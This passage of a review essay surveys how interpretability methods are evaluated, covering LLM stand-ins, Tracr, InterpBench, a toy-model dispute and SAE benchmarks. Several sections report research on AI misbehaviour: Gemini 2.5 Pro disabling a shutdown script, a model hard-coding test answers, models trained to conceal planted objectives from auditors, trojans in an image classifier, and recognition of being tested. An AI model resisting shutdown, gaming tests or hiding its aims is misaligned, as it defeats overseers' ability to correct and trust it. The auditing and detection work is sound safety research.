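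Expectations differ in human-computer interaction. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that the field has a strong ethos of checking that a system does its intended job. Suh and colleagues ask whether papers with human studies tend to go to CHI, a leading conference in the field, rather than NeurIPS, but leave the question for later work. If these papers do tend to go to CHI, counting only those at machine learning conferences makes user studies look rarer than they are, and the researchers who develop explanation methods may seldom see the results.

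### Language models in place of participants

The auto-interpretability score for SAE features is a simulatability test with a language model as the participant and a one-sentence description as the explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the score mixes up the quality of the description with the quality of the feature. Suppose a feature responds to legal terms in contracts but not in news reports, and the model that writes the description has seen only contracts, so it writes "legal terms". Given five new contracts and five news reports of trials, the predicting model predicts that the feature is active in all ten and is right only about the contracts. The feature gets a poor score although it has a simple meaning. The opposite error also occurs, since features from randomised networks can get good scores.

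Researchers also use models as stand-ins for people when they evaluate explanations of a model's outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained a second model to predict the original model's outputs, and scored explanations by how much they improved the second model's accuracy. The paper justifies this by citing earlier work in which such scores correlated with human judgements. But the two models had the same architecture, so the second may be able to use information that a person could not. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers, and a plain template quoting the most influential sentence often helped it more than fluent prose did. That fits the human studies in which people's preferences were a poor guide.

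A capable language model standing in for a human participant may not need the explanation at all. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where half the outputs were wrong. Always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the stand-in scored above 70% after seeing only the task description and class names. It must therefore have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both models.

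Adding explanations changed these predictions only slightly, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For a classifier that guesses professions from short biographies, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the class. The stand-in's average score on the set of professions that included dentists was 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped more when classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

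Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" makes the stand-in learn from the examples and explanations, but this remedy can fail because an explanation can score well just by naming the hidden class. Poché and colleagues showed this by adding a fake method whose explanation was only that name. It beat all the real methods, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend using it as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes.

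The choice of stand-in also affects how useful an explanation appears. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. The same explanation will therefore seem less useful as judges improve. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released their 130,000 human responses partly so that others could develop automated measures and check them against people, which seems better than assuming that any language model is an adequate stand-in.

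### Evaluating agents that do the research

Language models now also carry out interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built from Claude Opus 4.1, that designs experiments on each component of a known circuit and describes what the component does. The agent ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched those in six published circuit analyses. The agent did fairly well, but overall no better than Claude did when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request.

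This evaluation treats the published analyses as ground truth, and some of them are questionable. One described an attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token (roughly, the previous word). When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might behave more regularly on the sentences in the original analysis, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show the pattern either. An agent that accurately reported these inconsistent results would lose marks for disagreeing with the published analysis.

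The agent may also know the answers already. When asked without any experiments, Claude listed the heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory, and GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing them. For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm much like the published one. To see how far the agent relied on evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

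shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance hardly changed until α passed about 0.7, and then it fell substantially, so memory alone didn't produce the answers. The earlier plateau is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been relying on memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and scored, from −1 to 1, whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the published groups scored 0.21. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings that scored higher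 also tended to agree better with the published ones. But the measure applies only to the grouping, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but misdescribed them as detectors of repeated names would get the same score as one that described them correctly.

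## Does success on networks with known mechanisms carry over?

Haklay and colleagues graded their agent against published circuit analyses, which were a doubtful standard. Researchers can create a more reliable one by building a known mechanism into a network and testing whether a method finds it. But such a network differs from the ones people want to understand, and the more realistic its builders make it, the less sure they are that it contains that mechanism and nothing else.

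### Data with a known answer

The least realistic approach controls only the data, as Hooker and colleagues did when they first tested ROAR on artificial numbers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) lists similar earlier experiments with photographs, which made the background of an image predict its label or reassigned labels to similar effect.

Suppose the label depends only on whether a photograph shows a lawn, and dogs and cats appear equally often with and without one. A network that labels new photographs correctly must be using the lawn, so a saliency map that marks the dog is wrong. If most of the dogs were on lawns, the network could use either, and knowing the data would not settle which. Even in the balanced version, nobody knows whether the network recognises grass by colour or texture, or which neurons do the work. Lindner and colleagues point out that these techniques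 provide a known explanation for only part of a model. (The artificial activations on which SAEs missed most of the true features are a related case, where every feature was known but no network had computed them.)

### Mechanisms that researchers write themselves

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because people wrote the program, the network's whole mechanism is known. One of their programs reads a string of letters and reports at each position what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr translates operations on single positions, such as the marking, into MLP layers, and operations that combine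 positions, such as the averaging, into attention heads. A method for finding circuits succeeds on this model if it picks out the components that do the marking and averaging, and no others.

Unlike an ordinary network, a compiled model has mostly zero weights. It also reserves a separate place in its activations for each variable in the program, whereas trained networks seem to pack several concepts into the same neurons. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing them. The letter-counting model carries 14 numbers at each position, and they could reduce these to six without hurting its performance. But a compressed model that sorted numbers almost perfectly no longer followed its program exactly. The original recorded where each number should go by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to use a single quantity. The compressed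 model's layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement rather than a full validation.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a network to contain a chosen circuit instead of writing its weights. They start with a program, usually one that Tracr can compile, and a fresh transformer with more attention heads than the program needs. They assign each step of the program to a component and leave some heads without a job. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

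- The network gives the wrong answer to an input b.
- The researchers patch an assigned component with its activation from another input s, and the network's output differs from what the program would output after the same replacement.
- They patch an unassigned component in the same way, and the output changes.

The last penalty is their addition to an older technique. In symbols, it is

Σ Loss(y_b, M(b; U ← s))

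where y_b is the right answer for b, M is the network, U is an unassigned component and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Without this penalty, a network could pass every test of its assigned components while other components also affected the answer, and Gupta and colleagues found that this happened.

They released 86 such models and used 16 of them to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. A method scored well if it ranked the true circuit's connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had found little difference between these methods, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, like the one for indirect objects in GPT-2. Those circuits may be incomplete.

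A method can fail on a planted circuit for a reason that is absent from ordinary networks. This weakens the claim by Gupta and colleagues that their benchmark is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on large language models. They observed very small gradients in their models, possibly because training continued until every replacement had the intended effect on the validation data. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, so it may have failed because of how the researchers planted the circuits. Small gradients can't fully explain the failure, though, since another method that uses gradients did about as well as ACDC.

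The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. The one that identifies indirect objects has six layers of four heads and contains a simplified version of the circuit found in GPT-2 small.

### When researchers disagree about a toy model

Researchers can train a small network in the ordinary way, rather than planting a mechanism in it, and then work out what it learned. If they succeed, the mechanism can't be dismissed as artificial. But it is hard to know whether they have succeeded, as a dispute over networks that combine permutations shows.

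Imagine five cards in a row. A permutation is a rule for rearranging them, and there are 120 such rules. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output the single permutation ab that has the same effect as applying both. It has one hidden layer. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that it solves the task by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

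tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. There are several such systems of matrices, called irreducible representations, and two of them predicted 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The same two accounted for almost all of the network's input and output weights. Deleting what the account treated as noise did no harm and often improved the network's performance.

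Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found neurons that sort permutations into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the permutations that move the first card to third place.

On their account, one neuron helps test whether the first card ends up last. The first permutation moves that card to some position, and the second moves whichever card is in a certain position to the end of the row. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts one permutation's number from the other's. If the positions match, the result is zero and the first card ends up last. With enough tests of this kind, the network can identify the answer.

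These neurons use an activation function that turns negative results into zero. This hides half of the mismatches, so the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed. If this explanation is right, replacing the activation function with the absolute value should make the task easier. Stander and colleagues tried this and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

ICML accepted the first paper in 2023 and the second in 2024. The second paper discussed the conflict and argued that most of the evidence for the matrix multiplication explanation fit the coset explanation equally well.

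In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both papers had described real properties of the neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. In one of the systems of matrices, each permutation's matrix moves five points in four-dimensional space just as the permutation moves five cards in a row. A neuron's weight for a permutation depends on where that permutation's matrix sends one of these points. The neuron's weights therefore come from a single system of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen, and are equal for all permutations that send the point to the same place, as Stander and colleagues had seen.

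This account explained why networks learn one of the systems much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest set of points that the matrices move among themselves has five members in the common system and ten in the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common system and 100 for the rare one.

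Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's outputs could differ from it. If the idealised network scores the right answer above the others by more than that amount, the real network must get it right too. Across 100 networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but almost nothing for about half. Many of the networks with almost no guarantee differed from the explanation in specific ways, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100. A similar calculation based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, although they concede that this may be partly because the calculation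 was looser than necessary.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have refuted it.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute as its leading example of credible, peer-reviewed papers that contradict each other. The contradiction was about the algorithm, but most of the measurements were compatible, and reviewers who checked only whether the measurements supported each paper's explanation could reasonably have accepted both. Researchers had similarly described two apparently different algorithms for modular addition, nicknamed the clock and the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in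 Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that each neuron in a similar network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. Unlike the networks in the dispute, this one squares its neurons' inputs and trains on every possible pair. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, still includes the question of which algorithm a network will learn when many fit the training data.

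A toy model whose mechanism researchers worked out after training is a less reliable test of an interpretability method than a network built to implement a known mechanism. In 2023, a benchmark based on the best published account of these toy models would have marked a method wrong for finding cosets.

### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ordinary image classifier instead of trying to specify a whole mechanism. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong label. To plant one, they changed a small share of the training images (about one in 3,000 for most trojans) and trained the classifier a little longer. Its accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

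| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the label "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | An elephant-skin texture makes the label "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork makes the label "cicada" | 31–43% |

The natural objects are the most realistic triggers. Any classifier trained on ImageNet will probably learn to associate forks with food, and the planted link between forks and cicadas is the same kind of association, except that forks have nothing to do with cicadas.

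Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate images from scratch to show what makes the classifier choose a label. Seven of the methods already existed, and four of those were versions of feature visualisation. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together and did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

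This is a poor result on a fairly easy version of the task. Someone who sees a blurry image with a few prongs might pick "fork" from a list of eight but not think of a fork without the list, and an engineer looking for an unknown fault has no list. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. But they doubt that failure on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool, because the benchmark has only 12 trojans and the results may depend on the survey's design.

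They also tested saliency maps on an even easier task, marking the trigger patch in an image that already contained it. Most of the 16 methods did little or no better than an edge detector. The researchers knew where the patch was and, unlike with an outline of a dog, knew that it changed the classifier's answer.

### Language models with something to hide

A trojan is a crude model of what worries safety researchers most, which is a language model that pursues an aim its developers don't know about and conceals it. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model and other teams try to discover the aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found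 the hidden objective. This shows that an audit can work, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the rate may differ for other models. Auditing games with human teams are also a slow way to compare tools, because people who have learned the answer can't play the same game again.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent that could play as often as they liked. They planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all. They trained two of the four on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which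 the model had behaved that way. They then trained one version in each pair to imitate evasive answers instead of confessing. The other version also received confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made it better at concealment.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged at least one correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

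Five of the tools were white-box, meaning that they read or changed the target model's activations. They included SAEs and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. The most successful tool did not use the model's internals. It had a second language model write many text openings, which the target model continued without the usual chat format. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time overall with this tool, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers had made the target model.

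| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average for white-box tools, compared with chat alone | Text-continuation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Imitation and counterexamples | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Imitation only | About the same (34%) | A modest gain |
| Demonstrations | Imitation and counterexamples | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

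The text-continuation tool probably did so well in the first two rows because those models had learned from documents, and the tool gets them to write more documents. An auditor who doesn't know how a model acquired its aims can't count on the tool matching the model's training in this way.

The white-box tools may also have had an advantage in the first row because Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker training in concealment. These 12 covered six of the 14 behaviours. The best-documented success for SAEs came from one of them, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with SAEs, and in 15 with each of two tools that worked only through prompts.

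A tool can score poorly even when it finds a useful clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never worked out what the model was doing. A more capable agent might have followed the clue.

The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. In a real audit, someone would have to decide which of the ten guesses to believe, and the model might have no hidden behaviour.

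### From planted cases to real ones

The usual argument for these tests is that a method that can't find a mechanism in a small network with one job is unlikely to find one in a large network with thousands. So failure should count against a method, while success should only qualify it for harder tests. This is mostly right, but a reviewer still has to ask why the method failed. If it failed because the planted circuit had tiny gradients or the agent misread a useful clue, the result is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere.

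A tool that finds an aim trained into a model on purpose may not find one that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of its activations. A tool that seems to detect a hidden aim may be detecting these traces of recent training, which an aim that emerged gradually might not leave.

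Defenders of planted tests reply that the tests can be made more realistic, and researchers have made some progress on this. The weights in Gupta and colleagues' models are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's are. Removing the components that ACDC had rejected also changed the models' accuracy in a way closer to what happens in ordinary networks. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, which removed an easy way to get the answer that a competent deceiver wouldn't offer.

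AuditBench is also the nearest thing to a direct test of transfer. Its models share a base model and a set of behaviours, and differ only in how the researchers planted and concealed those behaviours. Gains on the easiest models mostly disappeared on the hardest. If success doesn't carry over from one way of planting a behaviour to another, it is optimistic to expect it to carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. But only the more varied and realistic models revealed this problem, which supports the defenders' case for building them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble. A tool that succeeds on all of them is less likely to depend on traces left by any one planting method.

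Making the models more realistic still makes it less certain what the correct answer is. Compression made Tracr's sorting model depart from its program. In Gupta and colleagues' models, setting components outside the circuit to zero changed the output, which may mean that the planted circuits don't fully describe how the models work, though zeroing is known to be an unreliable test. Llama already had quirks before anyone planted one, so an agent that reported a genuine flaw could fail for not finding the planted one. A planted model can also look realistic in the respects that someone thought to check and be odd in others. Gupta and colleagues' models had ordinary-looking weights, and only manual inspection revealed their odd gradients.

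## Should usefulness on a practical task decide?

It is hard to be sure what a planted model contains, but people can usually agree on whether a filter has caught a request for help with a crime. They can check the answers to practical tasks like this without understanding the network. Some researchers therefore want to judge interpretability methods by how much they help with such tasks, compared with methods that explain nothing. Stephen Casper, an early advocate of this engineer's standard, applied it with colleagues when they tested whether tools helped people find planted triggers.

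The fullest case for judging interpretability research by its practical usefulness is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In it, the company's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now works directly on problems it expects to matter for the safety of future AI. Since the team can't test future systems yet, it chooses a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards the real goal. For example, a team that wants to find hidden aims in powerful systems might practise on a current model with a planted aim. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

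The team also tries simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

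DeepMind's main example does involve a network's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic derived a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simple direction, despite years of work on them. An auditor would want to know about the 8%, but the experiment doesn't fully explain it. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. DeepMind's team doubts this but agrees that researchers have to check.

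### Detecting harmful requests

The same team had already tested SAEs on a task of its own. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, for something harmful. They wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability and in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

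The usual method is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total marks the prompt as harmful. Because the probe can use thousands of numbers, it might pick up accidental cues in the training prompts. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features to avoid this problem and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

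They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, a text meant to bypass the model's safety training, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. They also made some harmful texts harmless by changing the request, for example by asking only for synonyms of the key words. A probe that reacted only to alarming words would misclassify these texts.

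The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts. About 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts from the same sources. But they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where they were supposed to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

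The SAEs did help with the dataset. The features that the probes relied on showed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so the researchers removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that this slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting and failed on prompts without it.

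Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions on many more datasets. Ordinary classifiers did better than SAEs on average when training data were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. SAEs initially looked good at finding misleading cues and faulty datasets, but simple methods did about as well. In a separate post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that SAEs repeatedly seemed to win until the team worked hard on the competing method. A reviewer who sees a new method beat a baseline should therefore ask how much effort went into the baseline.

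### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The 500 concepts came from the automatically written labels of SAE features, and each had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

To test steering, they gave Gemma models ordinary instructions while pushing them towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

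3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero too, so a model that just repeats "bridge" gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model to do it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both jobs from the examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
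| Difference in means: subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAEs' poor detection score was largely due to the labels, since choosing features with the training examples raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. But this was hardly better than counting words, which may have done well because a language model wrote the examples and used tell-tale words. Detection and steering should be treated as separate tasks, because the linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worse than the SAEs. A direction can therefore be an excellent sign of a concept without having much influence on what the model writes.

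Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. Some features respond to the model's input and others affect its output, but few do both. When they strengthened a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model just repeated "school". Strengthening a feature for hair by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. To find features that affect the output, they strengthen a feature on a neutral prompt and check whether the words associated with it become much more likely.

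In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features that did well on this check raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, and in a later layer from 0.387 to 0.470. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 there, and prompting about 1.07 in both. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. Their own scores were well above those before they filtered anything, so the choice of features accounts for only part of it. The filtered averages also omit every concept whose feature failed the check, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include all of them. (According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), another way of choosing features also improved steering, on three models.)

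Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with the tags people had put on their Stack Exchange posts. For example, they looked for features that were active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a lenient version of Arad and colleagues' check. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. Their comparison with LoRA also has a problem, because they used LoRA's score on AxBench's original concepts instead of testing it with the new labels. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, which are simpler, and LoRA might have too.

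The replies also differ from AxBench in what they test. AxBench starts from a concept and tests whether a method can steer towards it, whereas both replies search for features that steer well. They provide good evidence that some features have the effects their labels suggest. But a developer who needs to steer a model away from giving medical advice needs a method that works for that concept, even if features for other concepts steer better.

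### Locating a variable

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on finding where a network stores an intermediate result, a task that only a researcher would want done. Suppose a model reads that a box is brown and has to pick its colour from A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that the model first works out that the answer is in fourth place and then looks up the letter there. To test whether certain features store the position, they used activation patching, replacing the features' values with those from a question whose answer is in second place. If the features do store the position, the model should now answer B.

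The table shows the percentage of such replacements that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The same training procedure chose the best neurons and the best SAE features. A "neuron" here is a single number in the activation.

| What the researchers replaced | Position of the answer (Gemma 2) | Letter of the answer (Gemma 2) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2) | Carried digit in a sum (Llama 3.1) |
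|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 79 | 95 | 75 | 52 |
| Neurons | 56 | 89 | 63 | 52 |
| SAE features | 48 | 76 | 64 | 41 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 62 | 48 | 35 |

SAE features beat neurons on this average only once, by one point, across all the models and variables for which MIB reports both. That is a bad result for SAEs, which are meant to provide better units than neurons. The learned directions usually won, but they had an advantage because they were the only units trained for the variable in question.

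All the methods did poorly on the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a "carry the one" variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate. So a low score can mean that the method is bad or that the researchers were wrong about how the network does arithmetic.

### SAEBench and its audit

Researchers also need to know whether one SAE is better than another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Developers of new types had mostly reported how well an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of active features, but *SAEBench* found that this poorly predicted results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, rebuilt activations slightly worse than some others but separated different concepts much better.

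In two of the tests, the researcher switches features off. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researcher trains a probe to recognise professions from biographies in which, say, all the doctors are men, then switches off the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much less the probe relies on gender. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher switches off the features that matter most to one probe and measures whether it loses more accuracy than probes for other classes.

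Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, audited six tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). (Chanin's audit has an entry on ICML's 2026 website, but the entry doesn't indicate whether it was part of the main programme or a workshop.)

Reseed noise is the amount by which a score changes when the SAE stays the same. The tests involve random choices, such as which features to examine, and a random seed determines these. Chanin ran each test on one SAE with five different seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then two SAEs tested once each must differ by more than

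2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, where the threshold was 0.008 for an average score of 0.80. For TPP with 50 features switched off, the threshold was 0.083 for an average score of only 0.094. One SAE could therefore score almost twice as high as another by luck.

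Discriminability is a test's ability to tell different SAEs apart. Low reseed noise doesn't guarantee it, because scores also change when someone trains the same kind of SAE again. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and compared the differences between variants with the differences between repeats and between snapshots during training. Only seven of 34 measurements clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR with ten features switched off, a different variant scored best in each of the three repeats. A researcher who trained each variant only once could therefore report, in good faith, an improvement that would disappear if they trained the variants again.

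SCR and TPP had more basic faults too. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from known features and measured how well each one recovered them. With ten features switched off, TPP had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.03). SCR correlated fairly well (0.65), yet it gave a perfect SAE, built directly from the known features, a lower score than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 features switched off, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

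This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs somewhat, since SCR and TPP were among the five tests on which they had done best. Sparse probing did well in the audit, but a consistent score doesn't necessarily show how much an SAE has learned. When the probe could use 16 SAE features to detect a single known feature, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99, although their recovery of the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues had also found a setting in which an SAE with fixed random directions matched a fully trained one on sparse probing.

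### Can a method win without explaining anything?

The linear probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly does not explain what it is detecting, and prompting reveals nothing about the inside of a network. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a filter. DeepMind's team now includes in its scope any work that either aims at understanding or uses a model's internals, so a probe that explains nothing still counts as a success. But the missing explanation matters a great deal to a reviewer whose conference asks whether a paper explains a network.

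Sam Marks, who worked on the auditing game with a hidden objective, raised a different problem in comments on the negative results. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not lead to sparse probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they may not, however good the SAE is. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

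Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. Marks's objection doesn't apply to this probe, but it too did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations. The SAE apparently discarded information that mattered for the task.

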